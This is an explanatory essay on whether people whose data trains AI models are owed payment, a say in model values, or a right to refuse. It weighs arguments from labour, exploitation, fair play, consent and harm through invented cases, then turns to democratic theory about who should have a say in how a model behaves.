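# What AI developers owe the people whose data trained their models: payment, a say in model values, or a right to refuse

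## Who supplies the data, who gains from the model, and where do they disagree?

A foundation model is a large AI model that a developer trains on broad data and then adapts to many uses, such as answering questions and writing software. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. People supply the data, which include novels, forum posts, photographs, recorded speech, computer code, private chats with chatbots, and workers' ratings of a model's answers. A data contributor is anyone whose material is used in training, whether or not they know it.

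People disagree about whether contributing data gives anyone a claim on the finished model. Some contributors want payment, while others want a say in how the model behaves or the right to keep their material out. Another serious position is that developers owe contributors nothing merely for having contributed. Telling these positions apart takes some knowledge of how training works, because novelists, chatbot users and paid raters contribute at different stages, and their material is used differently.

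### Three stages of training

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most data. The developer gathers text and other media, splits the text into tokens (words or fragments of words), and has the model predict each token from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the many numbers that determine its output, to make the correct tokens slightly more probable. Over trillions of tokens, the model learns grammar, facts, styles of writing and a good deal of reasoning. It doesn't keep a record of who wrote what, and each person's writing adjusts the same parameters as everyone else's.

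OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure under EU rules, describes the data behind a model that went on the European market in September 2026. The training data included more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video. Some of the text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and some from OpenAI's own crawling, with collection running from about March 2013 to May 2026. Partner organisations supplied non-public archives. Earlier OpenAI models generated further material, so people whose writing trained those models also contributed indirectly to this one.

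Most people whose pages were scraped have no practical way to find out whether their work is in the training data. OpenAI describes a crawler that respects robots.txt, a file in which a website's operator can tell crawlers to stay away, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1 describes a similar practice. But people who posted on someone else's site don't control that file. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on the disclosure rules mentions a list of the top 10% of scraped domains. In the corresponding entry, OpenAI lists kinds of site, such as research repositories and "community and general-interest sites", but no domains. Other contributors never published anything. A linguist or a broadcaster recorded them, and the recording went online decades later.

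A pretrained model continues text fluently but does not reliably do what a user asks. In the second stage, fine-tuning, the developer trains it on examples of good answers and then on preference annotation, in which people rate or rank the model's outputs. In a common method, the developer fits a second model that gives each answer a score *r*, chosen so that the probability of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(*r*A − *r*B)). Equal scores mean even odds. Further training then makes the main model more likely to give high-scoring answers. If 70 of 100 raters prefer A, the fitted gap between the scores is about 0.85, and training favours A. The 30 who preferred B affect the model only by making that gap smaller.

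Paid annotators know that they are training a model, though not always whose. Anthropic engages them through data work platforms for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing (trying to provoke bad behaviour). The tasks can be very specific. Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025) describes people sorting and annotating material so that a system can learn to write an autopsy report. Demographic information about these workers is patchy. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) reports that the raters in one Anthropic project from 2022 all lived in the United States, that 68% were white, and that roughly 80% were 45 or younger. Anthropic's 2026 system card describes the tasks but gives no such breakdown.

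Chatbot users also contribute at this stage, but far fewer of them know it. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examines the privacy policies of six large US developers. All six appear to train on users' chats by default, some without offering an opt-out, and four appear to include children's chats. Anthropic's current default dates from 25 September 2025. Before then, the company trained only on the chats of users who had opted in, according to Open Terms Archive's *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*.

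A single rating can have two contributors. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, describes hundreds of contractors who read real ChatGPT conversations for OpenAI, summarise what the user seems to want, and then rate and criticise several possible replies. The contractor has a contract and an hourly task. The user, in some of the conversations that Cox saw, had asked ChatGPT to keep the matter private. (OpenAI removes usernames and filters out personal details first, and concedes that the filter misses some.)

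In mid-2024, Grosse and Ebert surveyed 906 British adults who used chatbots at least weekly for *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025). About 54% did not know that developers could use their data to improve a model, 36% knew, and the rest believed that this did not happen. Three quarters were unsure whether they could opt out. In June 2026, DuckDuckGo's *Survey* of US adults found that 53% did not know, or were not sure, that their conversations are used for training. DuckDuckGo sells privacy, so it has an interest in this finding, and the two samples differ too much to show a trend. Still, neither result supports treating an unchanged default setting as informed agreement.

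In the third stage, the developer trains the model towards written principles. Anthropic calls its document a constitution and describes the later training of Claude as aimed at the values set out there. In the basic technique, a model drafts answers and the same or another model compares them with the written principles. These comparisons replace some of the human ratings. In practice, developers mix this stage with the second. The direct contributors are now the few people who write the principles, although the model still learns what words like "honest" or "harm" mean from the millions of people whose writing is in the pretraining data. As training goes on, fewer people contribute and each has more deliberate influence over the model's conduct, so the people who supplied the most material had the least chance to steer it.

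### Contributors, beneficiaries and affected parties

A beneficiary is anyone who gains from a trained model, whether as its developer, an investor or a user. An affected party is anyone whose interests depend on how the model behaves, including people who neither supplied data nor use the model, such as a job applicant whose CV an employer feeds to a chatbot. These groups' interests conflict. LaCroix (2026) argues in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that one cannot ask whether an AI system is aligned with human values without asking for whom, because developers, users, regulators and affected people often want incompatible things. LaCroix gives the example of predictive policing, where the communities most affected by the system have the least access to ways of correcting it.

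One person can hold all of these roles, though. More than a billion people use AI, and ChatGPT alone has over 900 million users, as Cox notes. Many of them have written reviews, posts or code that a crawler has collected, and many add to the data each time they chat. Annotators also overlap with the other groups. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) reports that they include laid-off professionals, underemployed writers and recent graduates with advanced degrees, so someone whose short story was scraped may now be rating a model's fiction by the hour.

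Contributors and users overlap, but they do not all benefit equally. An investor and a student with a free account benefit by very different amounts, and some contributors have never used a chatbot. The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, studied "co-generated data", which people other than its holder helped to produce. In its scenarios, which ranged from paid data work to Instagram, standard terms and conditions could move rights from creators to larger companies. When a developer then pays a platform for an archive, the platform may keep all the money. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) tries to correct for this by treating creators and their intended audience as the primary stakeholders, ahead of distributors and the AI industry.

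### Four invented cases

A crime novelist has published eleven books, and a developer has trained a model on copies of several that are on the open web. She does not want the model to write chapters in her style for anyone who asks. One of its users has read all eleven books, knows the twelfth is two years away, and wants the model to write such chapters.

A hypothetical retired heating engineer spent twelve years answering strangers' questions about boilers on a forum, unpaid, and has just learned that the platform passed his posts to an AI company. Real people have made similar discoveries. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) includes a comment from someone who was "completely horrified" to find out that two years of posts on a platform had gone into training. The engineer is calmer, and would accept the training if the model sent people back to the forum, where somebody might notice that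 they were asking the wrong question, and told them to leave the gas valve alone. But a user whose house is cold at eleven at night wants the model to give the repair steps.

A pharmacist who lost her job rates medical answers for a contractor. Her instructions are to score complete, warm replies highly. She thinks the model should more often decline and send the person to a pharmacist, but many users turned to the model because they could not get an appointment with anyone. Of the four contributors, she has the clearest agreement, and she was paid. She also worries that she may be training her replacement, which her instructions don't mention. Longreads, introducing a feature on such workers, describes each job as lasting only until machines can imitate the skill.

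About 9,000 people speak a certain small language. In the 1970s a regional radio station recorded their parents and grandparents telling stories and singing, and the archive is now online. By custom, some of the songs belong to particular families, and the elders don't want a machine to perform them. One singer's granddaughter, who grew up in the capital and speaks only the national language, would like a model to teach her the language, including the songs. Most of the recorded speakers have died. The elders and the granddaughter supplied no recordings, so they are affected parties rather than contributors. A scheme that dealt only with individual contributors would leave them out. The Open Data Institute found the same kind of gap in existing law, in the rights of communities and collectives.

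The conflicts are hard to resolve because each of these users is asking for something reasonable, and granting a contributor's wish in full means refusing somebody else.

### What a contributor might claim

People who supply data might make three kinds of claim. The first is to benefit-sharing, which means that those who provide a resource receive part of the gains from it, in money or in kind. For the novelist that might be a licence fee, and for the radio archive it might be a free transcription tool in the local school. The second is to voice, a recognised part in deciding how a model should behave, without the power to block it. The third is to a veto, the power to stop a use.

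Paying contributors and giving them a say are separate matters. *Can Data Work be Reparative?* (2026) discusses Tattle, an Indian technology group whose datasets include a list of slurs for use with language models. One question is whether contributors should get something like royalties if the dataset earns money, and another is what rights they should have in governing it. A contributor could receive royalties without any say over which words belong on the list, or have that say without being paid. Rating a model's answers doesn't automatically give someone a say either. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes between annotation that extends the developer's own judgment, annotation that serves as evidence, and annotation that carries authority. A pharmacist who rates answers would have a real part in the decision only if the ratings carried authority.

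A veto over the use of one's own work would affect other people far less than a veto over the whole model. If each of the novelist's eleven books runs to 100,000 words, or about 130,000 tokens, together they make up at most one seven-millionth of the text that trained GPT-6 Astra. The developer would hardly notice if she kept them out. But if every contributor could veto the whole model, a single refusal among many millions would leave everybody without it. People who demand "consent" often don't specify which veto they mean.

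Any of the three claims can concern how a developer uses data or how the finished model behaves, and satisfying one kind of claim may do nothing for the other. If the developer removed every copy of the novelist's books, the model might still be able to imitate her style passably from descriptions in reviews and fan essays. If the developer instead stopped the model from imitating her, her books would still be in the training data, and she might still want to be paid for them. The engineer, by contrast, cares little about his old posts and a good deal about the model's advice on gas boilers.

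A claim about how data is used mainly concerns the contributor and the developer. A claim about how the model should behave concerns every user and anyone else its behaviour affects, so it needs a stronger justification, and having supplied data may not be the best one. The pharmacist's argument for more caution depends on her knowledge of medicines, and it would be just as good if she had never rated an answer.

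### Why older disputes are relevant

Researchers were building valuable resources from strangers' small contributions before AI developers did. *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (2026), which concerns models trained on recordings of brain activity, points out that one person's brain patterns cannot support an AI system, but the pooled recordings of tens of thousands of people can support a very valuable one. Bioethicists have faced questions about who may build on such a pool and who shares in the proceeds for decades, in dealing with tissue samples, genetic information and biobanks, which store samples and health records for research.

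Countries have faced these questions over genetic resources. A company may develop a drug or a crop variety from a plant found in another country, and the Nagoya Protocol, a 2010 treaty, aims to secure a share of the benefits for the country and communities that provided the plant. Indigenous peoples have raised the same questions about records that outsiders made of their lands, languages and bodies, and have asked for authority over those records as well as a share of what comes from them. The questions also arise with biobanks, which ask volunteers for blood and medical histories before researchers have designed most of the studies that will use them.

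These precedents are more useful for questions about the use of data than about the behaviour of a model, because a drug does not give advice or take a side in an argument. On data use, they closely resemble AI training. In both cases, many people provide material to a distant user, and its value appears only later, often long after collection, when the terms on which they gave it are already fixed and some of them are dead.

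## Does supplying data create a moral claim on the model?

People dispute whether supplying training data gives someone a moral claim on the resulting model. A country assumes a similar claim when it asks for a share of the profits from products made with its native plants. Defenders of the claim in AI training rely on five arguments, about labour, exploitation, fair play, consent and harm. These are moral arguments, so a court could rule that training on a novel is legal without refuting any of them.

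### Labour

John Locke, the seventeenth-century English philosopher, held that people own themselves and therefore own their labour. Someone who works on a thing that nobody owns mixes her labour with it and makes it hers. Trystan Goetze (2024), in *AI Art is Theft*, applies this reasoning to programs that generate images:

1. People own their labour.
2. An artist who makes a picture out of materials free to everyone, such as ideas and techniques, mixes her labour with it and so owns it.
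3. Using what someone owns without her permission steals the labour she put into it.
4. Developers used billions of pictures without permission.

Goetze concludes that the developers stole artists' labour and had no right to build models from it. Goetze adds that if this is true of pictures, it is also true of ChatGPT and anything else built from scraped work.

Goetze considers several meanings of "art theft" before settling on theft of labour. Nobody lost a picture, so there was no heist. Image generators sometimes reproduce a training picture almost exactly, but too rarely for copying to be the main complaint. Imitation of style is much more common. Users of the image generator Stable Diffusion found that adding the name of Greg Rutkowski, a Polish artist, to a request gave them better fantasy scenes, but human beginners also imitate artists they admire. For theft of labour, Goetze quotes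 a digital artist who compares developers to people who send robots to harvest a farmer's wheat and deliver it to bakers, who may work hard but had no right to the wheat.

The argument's second premise is doubtful. Goetze's list of free materials includes language, concepts, stories and artistic processes. No one can own these, and they make up most of what a model retains. A model trained on the novelist's eleven books learns something about how to build suspense and how detectives talk. It may also memorise some passages, but it doesn't retain most of her sentences. The developer still had to copy the books whole to extract those patterns. So under the labour argument, she has a good complaint about the copying, which a licence fee or a right to refuse would address, and a much weaker one about the finished model.

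The philosopher Robert Nozick doubted that mixing labour with something creates ownership. He asked whether someone who pours a can of tomato juice into the sea comes to own the sea or just loses the juice. Goetze sets this doubt aside, but it is serious when the novelist's books make up at most a seven-millionth of the training text. Locke also said that people may take from the commons only if they leave "enough, and as good" for others. The legal scholar Peter Drahos, cited in Mazzi's *Post-Human Creativity and the Evaluation of Intellectual Property Justifications*, suggests that private ownership of knowledge may break that rule.

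### Exploitation

To exploit people is to take unfair advantage of them, and they may still come out ahead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) gives the example of a lost hiker who pays $1,000 for a bottle of water in the desert. She is better off than if the seller had walked past, yet the seller has treated her unfairly. Alan Wertheimer, the philosopher who did most to develop this idea, compared her position with what she would have had under a fair deal. Applied to training data, the argument is:

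1. A deal that benefits both sides is wrong if the stronger side uses the other's weak position to take an unfair share of the gain.
2. Developers gain a great deal from people's data, and most contributors get little beyond access to the product.
3. Contributors accept this because they cannot bargain.

Developers therefore exploit contributors and owe them the rest of a fair share. The argument doesn't require contributors to own or have lost anything, so a contributor who likes ChatGPT and uses it every day can still make it.

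Calling a deal exploitative requires some idea of a fair share. In the encyclopedia's example, a worker produces $10 of value an hour, could not live on less than $2, and gets $3. The deal creates a surplus of $8, of which the employer keeps $7. An equal split would mean a wage of $6. We can calculate this because we know what the worker's hour adds. The economist Joan Robinson defined exploitation as paying a worker less than their marginal product, the amount by which output would fall without that worker.

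By that standard, almost every individual contributor to a foundation model has added nothing. Suppose a stalled lorry needs sixty people to push it and a hundred turn up. The lorry would still move if any one of them left, so each person's marginal product is zero, even though it would not move if they all left. Paying each person an average share avoids this result but, as the encyclopedia notes about wages, ignores that some people contribute more than others.

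*AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons* (Williams, 2026) infers that contributors' material accounts for most of a major model's value. It bases this on an estimate by Kandpal and Raffel that the training material would be the model's largest cost if developers had to pay people to produce it. But material that is expensive to produce may add little value to a model. A report that took a year to write may add nothing to what a model has already learned from a thousand others.

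The argument also requires a deal, which the novelist never made. It better fits chatbot users, annotators, and people whose devices recorded them. *Can AI be Consentful?* (2025) describes a company that builds a synthetic voice from recordings of thousands of people, perhaps collected through their virtual assistants. The company and its customers get most of the benefit, while the speakers bear the privacy risk. But a user of a free chatbot gets a service that may be worth more than the chats, so it is hard to say in general that the split is unfair.

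The pharmacist who rates medical answers has the strongest case of the four invented contributors. She had lost her job when she took the work, the contractor that employs her knows what an hour of it is worth, and the wage could be higher. But the contractor would have done nothing wrong by not hiring her, and she prefers these terms to having no wage. Philosophers disagree about how hiring her could then be worse than not hiring her. Ferguson, in *Exploitation's grounding problem*, rejects the usual view that such deals are wrong because they divide the gains unfairly.

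### Fair play

The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart proposed a principle of fair play in 1955, and John Rawls developed it in 1964. They wanted to explain how people could have a duty to obey rules that they had never agreed to. In the case of AI, the principle leads to the following argument:

1. When people keep up a shared project at some cost to themselves, anyone who accepts the benefits owes a fair share of the burdens.
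2. Volunteers keep up Wikipedia, free software and many help forums at a cost in time and effort.
3. Developers accept large benefits from these projects and bear little of the burden.

So developers owe the projects a fair share.

The argument depends heavily on the word "accept". Simmons, in *Justification and Legitimacy*, imagines that a mad doctor kidnaps him and injects him with a drug that makes him cleverer and stronger. He has benefited without accepting anything. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* describes a similar difficulty from Nozick, in which a neighbourhood sets up a public address system and each resident runs it for a day, with music and stories. You have enjoyed listening from your window, and now it is your turn. Nozick thought that you had no duty to give up your day. Developers can't argue that they merely received a benefit, because they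 sent crawlers to fetch the material.

Developers cannot excuse themselves by saying that their use of Wikipedia does not burden its volunteers. Simmons describes a town that bans evening lawn watering to keep up water pressure, although half the residents could water without affecting it. Someone who waters anyway does no damage but still treats the neighbours unfairly. Simmons also suggests that each person's share of the burdens should be proportional to the benefits they receive, in which case the developers that gain most from Wikipedia owe it most.

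Most of the web is not a shared project. A novelist writes her books to sell them, and the people who review them are not cooperating with her or with each other. Where there is a shared project, its terms help decide what a fair share is. Wikipedia is open to everyone, and a reader who never edits a page does nothing wrong. Other projects require more. The GNU General Public License, as Williams explains, lets people use and change software freely, provided that they release anything derived from it under the same licence. It is unclear whether a trained model counts as derived.

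The principle of fair play supports the heating engineer's claim better than the novelist's. His forum depended on people who took answers and later gave some. The developer would owe the forum, so he would not be paid himself, but the developer could help with the forum's running costs or have the model send users there, which is close to what he wanted.

### Consent

Immanuel Kant held that one must never treat a person merely as a means to one's own ends. Goetze uses this principle to explain what is wrong with taking something that its owner still has afterwards. The argument can be put like this:

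1. It is wrong to use a person merely as a means.
2. Using her work for a purpose that she has not agreed to, either expressly or through a convention she shares in, uses her in that way.
3. Contributors did not agree in either way to AI training.

On this argument, training on their work without asking is wrong, however much good the model does.

The second premise includes the convention because artists constantly borrow from one another without asking. They expect this and mostly welcome it. Goetze argues that no such understanding covered the mass collection of pictures for training. In *Big data justice*, Spiekermann, Slavny and colleagues (2020) likewise argue that people who put information online did not and could not foresee this use of it. The Prindle Institute's *Who Should Own the Products of Generative AI?* concludes that these people could hardly have given even tacit consent.

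The argument that people couldn't have foreseen their data being used for training gets weaker every year. Data collection for GPT-6 Astra ran until about May 2026, more than three years after ChatGPT appeared, and many people who posted a recipe in 2025 knew it might be used this way. But foreseeing a use is not agreeing to it, and some authors have refused in print. *Don't train your model on my novel* reports that a sizeable minority of recent books, both traditionally published and self-published, carry statements on the copyright page forbidding AI training. These statements probably have no legal force, but a developer that trains on such a book can't claim to have mistaken the author's silence for consent.

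The second premise is still too broad. A critic who mocks the novelist's dialogue and a linguist who counts her adverbs both use her work for purposes she never agreed to, but neither treats her merely as a means. Kant's principle protects persons, and it covers a person's products only to the extent that using them is a way of using her. The consent argument is therefore strongest for material closely tied to the person, such as a private chat, a voice or a medical record, and weak for a public reply about boiler pressure.

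*Inspirational Responsibility, Intellectual Property, and AI Training* (Bozenhard 2026) discusses a 2026 paper in which James McIntyre looks for a right to refuse that doesn't depend on Kant. McIntyre argues that a website's owner may ban AI crawlers while letting people read, just as an art gallery may ban cameras while letting everyone look at the pictures, and that creators can bargain with the owner for this protection. Bozenhard objects that few creators have the power to bargain. Meta trains on public Facebook and Instagram posts going back to 2007, and in many countries users have no practical way to opt out. The engineer has the same problem, since the platform he would have to bargain with is the one that passed on his posts.

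### Harm

Among working artists this may be the most widely felt complaint. *Dream machine* (2026), which reviews several arguments made on creators' behalf, calls this economic one "the most cynical and the most powerful": unpaid work trains a system that later replaces the people who did it, and money moves from many scattered creators to a few platforms and their shareholders. It has two premises:

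1. It is wrong to take people's work and use it to destroy their living.
2. Developers train models on people's work, and the models then compete with those people for customers.

If both are true, developers owe the people they displace compensation or restraint. There is some evidence for the second condition. Concept artists for games and films have reported losing freelance commissions to image generators, according to an essay in the online publication Bot Populi, and Goetze mentions a Hollywood executive's forecast that AI might replace up to 90% of animation jobs.

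Competition does not usually wrong the loser. If a rival crime writer takes half of a novelist's readers, she has no claim against him, even if he learned plotting from her books. The harm from AI competition also has little to do with who contributed training data. An illustrator who never put a picture online loses commissions in the same way as one whose whole portfolio went into training, and a model trained only on licensed pictures would take work from both. This harm is a reason to help people whom AI displaces, many of whom contributed no data.

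Paying contributors might speed up their displacement. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) models a platform, similar to a stock photo site, where two creators sell their work and buyers can instead use an AI trained on both. A creator stays only while her income covers her fixed costs, and if she leaves, she takes her data with her. Without payment for data, her only income is a share of the revenue from her sales, so she would leave if she sold nothing. The platform therefore keeps the price of human work low enough for her to sell some.

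With payment for data, the weaker creator's income is αDP + αR/2, where *R* is the revenue from AI content and the two creators split their share of it equally. She may then stay on the platform even if she sells nothing. Because the platform no longer needs to protect her sales, it raises the price of human work, and more buyers switch to the AI even though it is no better or cheaper than before. She ends up only supplying data. Both creators earn more and the total gain rises, but consumers are worse off.

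The result depends on creators being able to withdraw their data, as they might when a licence comes up for renewal. A developer that already holds a novelist's books has less reason to keep her happy. Still, royalties for training may not help someone who wants to go on selling pictures. Goetze agrees that royalties would not undo the loss of opportunities.

### The case that contributors are owed nothing

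One can accept the opposing arguments and still think contributors' work is valuable. The novelist learned to write from several hundred books, many of them from a public library, and she doesn't send their authors a percentage of her earnings. The Prindle Institute considers a teacher who writes an essay to show students how to write philosophy. The essay shapes all their later work, but the teacher owns none of it. *why training ai cant be ip theft* (2025), a blog essay, objects that contributors would need a right to let people view a work while forbidding them to use it in making anything new. Defenders of AI training ask why learning by machine should cost money if human learning is free.

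The crawler's copying also leaves the engineer's posts on the forum, where the next person with a cold radiator can read them. Economists call such goods non-rivalrous because one person's use does not interfere with another's. Charging for bread makes sense because two people can't eat the same loaf, but charging people to read a public post would keep some readers out without conserving anything.

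Published knowledge is also a commons, which everyone draws on and nobody owns. Contributors have drawn on it all their lives. If each of them could charge for everything built on their contribution, hardly anyone could afford to make an encyclopedia, a search engine or a spelling checker. Molly White, who writes a technology newsletter, defends this position on free-culture grounds. She thinks it would probably be best for US courts to allow training, and warns that creators who lock up their work to keep AI companies out will shut out people without the money or time to negotiate, while the large companies may train on it regardless. In *Preserving the Freedom to Learn in AI*, Perault (2026) calls for a "freedom to learn" and argues that restrictions would hurt start-ups and concentrate the market. Perault writes for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies.

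Charging for data might also hurt users by raising the price they pay or limiting what the model knows. Someone whose parents never had internet access, and who now gets free legal or medical information from a chatbot, contributed no training data and took no part in any wrong. Much of the money might not reach contributors either. *ARTificial* (2024), a *Yale Law Journal* essay that argues creative workers deserve compensation, warns that under copyright law publishers and other intermediaries may keep it.

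Together, these points make a coherent position. People put knowledge where others could use it, others used it, and the result is available to nearly everybody, including the contributors. If AI companies become too rich, governments can tax them like any other rich companies and spend the money on whoever needs it most, without having to work out who wrote what.

### Scale, substitution and concentrated gains

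Critics of the learning analogy usually reply that machines learn on a different scale. A human artist studies a limited number of works and produces new ones slowly, while an image generator draws on hundreds of millions at once and can serve any number of customers. *Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use* proposes a separate right for copyright holders over AI training, and justifies it partly by how much material these systems can process.

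Scale alone does not make a harmless act wrong, since it multiplies the benefits too. But it matters here because the custom of free learning developed among people who could not take very much. A young novelist who learns from an older one buys some books, takes years over it, and eventually writes something that others can learn from. The teacher in the Prindle Institute's example likewise did not have to worry about being replaced by students. If a learner can replace most of its teachers within a few years, they may stop publishing, or publish only behind a paywall, and the custom no longer works for anyone. *Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use* gives the example of news publishers, who may lose advertising revenue when AI systems paraphrase their stories and readers stop visiting.

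Others look for a difference between human and machine learners. McIntyre suggests that people have a right to freedom of thought, which outweighs any control authors might have over learning from their work, and that a model has no such right. But McIntyre ultimately doubts that authors ever had such extensive control. Bozenhard proposes that human creators are answerable for how they use other people's work. We can blame a plagiarist and praise James Joyce for how he used Homer in *Ulysses*, but we can't blame or praise a model. This is true, but the company that chose the training data can answer for its choice. Bozenhard replies that responsibility may then be spread too widely, and concedes that it is still unclear what property right would follow.

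A stronger reply to the commons argument is that the gains are concentrated. Williams compares AI training with enclosure, the process by which English landowners turned common land into private property, mostly between 1600 and 1800. Williams says AI companies hope for trillions of dollars in revenue, while the money going back to the people who wrote the material is in the low billions, most of it from Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors. Williams admits the comparison is imperfect. Enclosure took the land away, whereas the web is still there, and AI also adds to the commons, for instance with new results in mathematics.

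What AI does damage, Williams argues, is the system that maintains the commons. Maintainers of free software have to deal with floods of poor AI-written submissions, and Wikipedia now forbids nearly all contributions written with a language model's help. This strengthens the fair-play argument, because the volunteers' burdens have grown while the developers' gains have too. (Many of the bad submissions come from users, so the developers are only partly to blame.)

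Spiekermann and colleagues accept that data are not used up, but object that free use increases inequality. They propose a progressive tax on data use, which would charge the heaviest users most. Such a tax would address the worry about concentrated gains well. But it gives contributors no special claim, because inequality is a reason to help people who have less, whether or not they supplied data. On this point, critics of free training and defenders of the "tax them like anyone else" view disagree less than they seem to.

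Copyhype, a copyright blog, asks why authors should be the exception when AI companies pay their engineers, chip suppliers and electricity bills. Scarcity is part of the answer, since two companies can't use the same chip or the same hour of an engineer's time at once. But companies also pay for software, which anyone can copy without using it up. They pay for it because developers need a reason to write the next version. The same reasoning applies to novels and news reports, but much less to forum posts from 2014, which their authors wrote for nothing and would have written anyway.

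### Accidental, tiny and paid contributions

Some people contribute data without doing anything, such as a passer-by in a photograph or a patient in a set of records. They put no labour into the material and took part in no shared project, so any claim they have must rest on consent or harm. The argument from consent is stronger for them than for most contributors, because they never chose to publish. The engineer, by contrast, worked for twelve years to explain boilers. He did not mean to train a model, but Locke's theory depends on whether he laboured, not on what he expected to come of it.

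Almost all contributions are tiny. A tiny contribution can still support a claim to payment, but the claim can be worth less than it costs to pay. Like the people pushing the lorry, contributors are more plausibly owed something together, which a developer might pay to forums, libraries or archives. The size of a contribution matters much less to a claim to refuse. The engineer could reasonably ask a developer to leave out his posts even if they were worth nothing to the developer.

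Payment settles a labour claim if the seller knew what she was selling. People who bought the novelist's books paid for copies to read, so her royalties don't cover training. The pharmacist's wage does cover it, so she has no further claim based on labour. She might still have a claim based on exploitation, if the contractor took advantage of her unemployment, or on harm, if she is training her replacement. *ARTificial* warns that expanding copyright could unfairly favour the novelist over the pharmacist, by rewarding creative work and ignoring the labelling and moderation that models also need.

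### People who are missing from the data

According to Bot Populi, more than 90% of the world's languages are "low-resource", meaning that computer scientists have little data in them. Models work worse in these languages. If developers shared their gains in proportion to data, speakers of these languages would also receive the smallest shares, while people who had written a lot online in English would receive much more. Arguments from labour, exploitation, fair play and consent all depend on something that a person supplied or did, so they can't support a claim by people who supplied nothing.

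People missing from the data can still have claims as affected parties. If a hospital uses a model that handles their language poorly, they are owed a safe service whether or not anyone ever recorded them. They may also have a claim to a share of the gains because they are poor, which is a stronger basis than having posted a lot. Collecting more of their speech would make models more useful to them, but it isn't enough by itself. Bot Populi describes "extractive inclusion", in which communities supply data but have no part in decisions about it. The elders who don't want a machine to sing their families' songs fear this. Whether a people can hold rights over such recordings as a group is a separate question.

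### Which argument supports which claim?

The table shows what each argument would justify if it were sound. None would give one contributor among millions a veto over a whole foundation model. The arguments also offer little support for giving contributors a voice, and that support mostly concerns the terms on which developers use data. A say in the model's values would need some other justification.

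| Argument | Benefit-sharing | Voice | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | Yes, as a fee for using the work | No | Yes, over one's own work |
| Exploitation | Yes, up to a fair share of the gain | Only in bargaining over pay and terms | No |
| Fair play | Yes, paid to the shared project | Only in setting the project's terms for reuse | Only if the project's terms already forbid the use |
| Consent | Only as the price of agreeing | No | Yes, over one's own data, and most strongly over private material |
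| Harm | Compensation for people displaced, whether or not they contributed | Yes, for affected parties | At most over particular uses, such as imitating a named artist |

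## Should contributors have a say in a model's values?

Any argument for giving contributors a say in how a finished model behaves probably has to come from political philosophy, which has long dealt with who should take part in a decision. Developers now make these decisions, and *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) notes that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has fully adopted the results of its own experiments in public deliberation.

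Suppose a developer wants to let others decide whether its model should answer medical questions directly or send people to a doctor. It could hold a vote, but it would first have to decide whether to invite its users, the people whose writing trained the model, the citizens of its home country, or everyone. Another vote can't settle this, because somebody would have to choose the voters for that one too. Political theorists call this the democratic boundary problem.

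### Who is affected, and how much?

The best-known answer is the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone affected by a decision should have some influence over it. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) traces the idea to a maxim in Justinian's law code, that what touches all must be approved by all. The political scientist Robert Dahl gave the principle its modern form and thought it was very likely the best general principle available. He also saw that it could give people a say in another country's decisions. A friend in Latin America had suggested to him, half seriously, that people there should vote in US elections because the results affected them so deeply. A widely used model raises the same difficulty, because its behaviour affects people in nearly every country.

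Fung and Gray count voting as influence, but also speaking at a public meeting, having a union, and rules that require decision-makers to review how a decision would affect people. A developer could therefore partly satisfy the principle without a global poll.

The principle includes contributors only in decisions that affect them. LaCroix counts as stakeholders both the people affected by a system's creation and those affected by its use, so the crime novelist has a stake in what the developer trains on. Her stake in the medical policy is the same as any other possible patient's.

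The narrower all-subjected principle gives a say only to people whom a decision-maker coerces or claims the authority to command. It suits states because they can fine and imprison people. A chatbot that declines to suggest a dose hasn't coerced anyone who can easily ask elsewhere. Most users would therefore get no vote, and contributing training data wouldn't entitle anyone to one. People who had no choice but to use the system would get a vote, such as benefit claimants in a country that handled claims only through a chatbot.

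Both principles leave open how much influence each person should have. Brighouse and Fleurbaey (2010), in *Democracy and Proportionality*, propose that power "should be proportional to individual stakes". Someone's stake is how much the decision affects how well her life goes, not how strongly she feels about it. They accept equal votes in national elections because citizens' stakes there are roughly equal. But suppose a policy would benefit 60 people by one unit each and harm 40 people by three units each. It passes by 60 to 40 with equal votes but fails by 120 to 60 if votes are weighted by stake, and rejecting it leaves people better off overall.

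Brighouse and Fleurbaey prove a general version of this. Let *I*(x) measure how well option x serves a person's interests, and weight her vote between x and y by |*f*(*I*(x)) − *f*(*I*(y))|. The function *f* can give priority to people who are badly off. If *f* is the square root, the vote of someone who would go from 1 to 4 has a weight of 1, while the vote of someone who would go from 100 to 103 has a weight of about 0.15. As long as people vote for their own interests, the option with the higher total of *f*(*I*) always wins. Voting is still necessary, because we can know how much someone has at stake without knowing which option she prefers.

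Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, also want votes weighted by how much each person has at stake, but they object to adjusting the weights to promote social justice. They argue that the rich would not end up with more votes because they own more, since the amount of money at stake is a poor measure of an interest. A few poor people who might lose a site important to their traditional way of life can together have a stronger interest than a billionaire with an investment to protect.

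Nobody can measure stakes precisely, and whoever estimated them for a foundation model would have a lot of power over the result. Brighouse and Fleurbaey offer proportionality as a guide, not as a ready method, but it still clearly implies that the amount of text a contributor supplied shouldn't affect her say unless it changes what she stands to gain or lose.

### Votes for the people who built it

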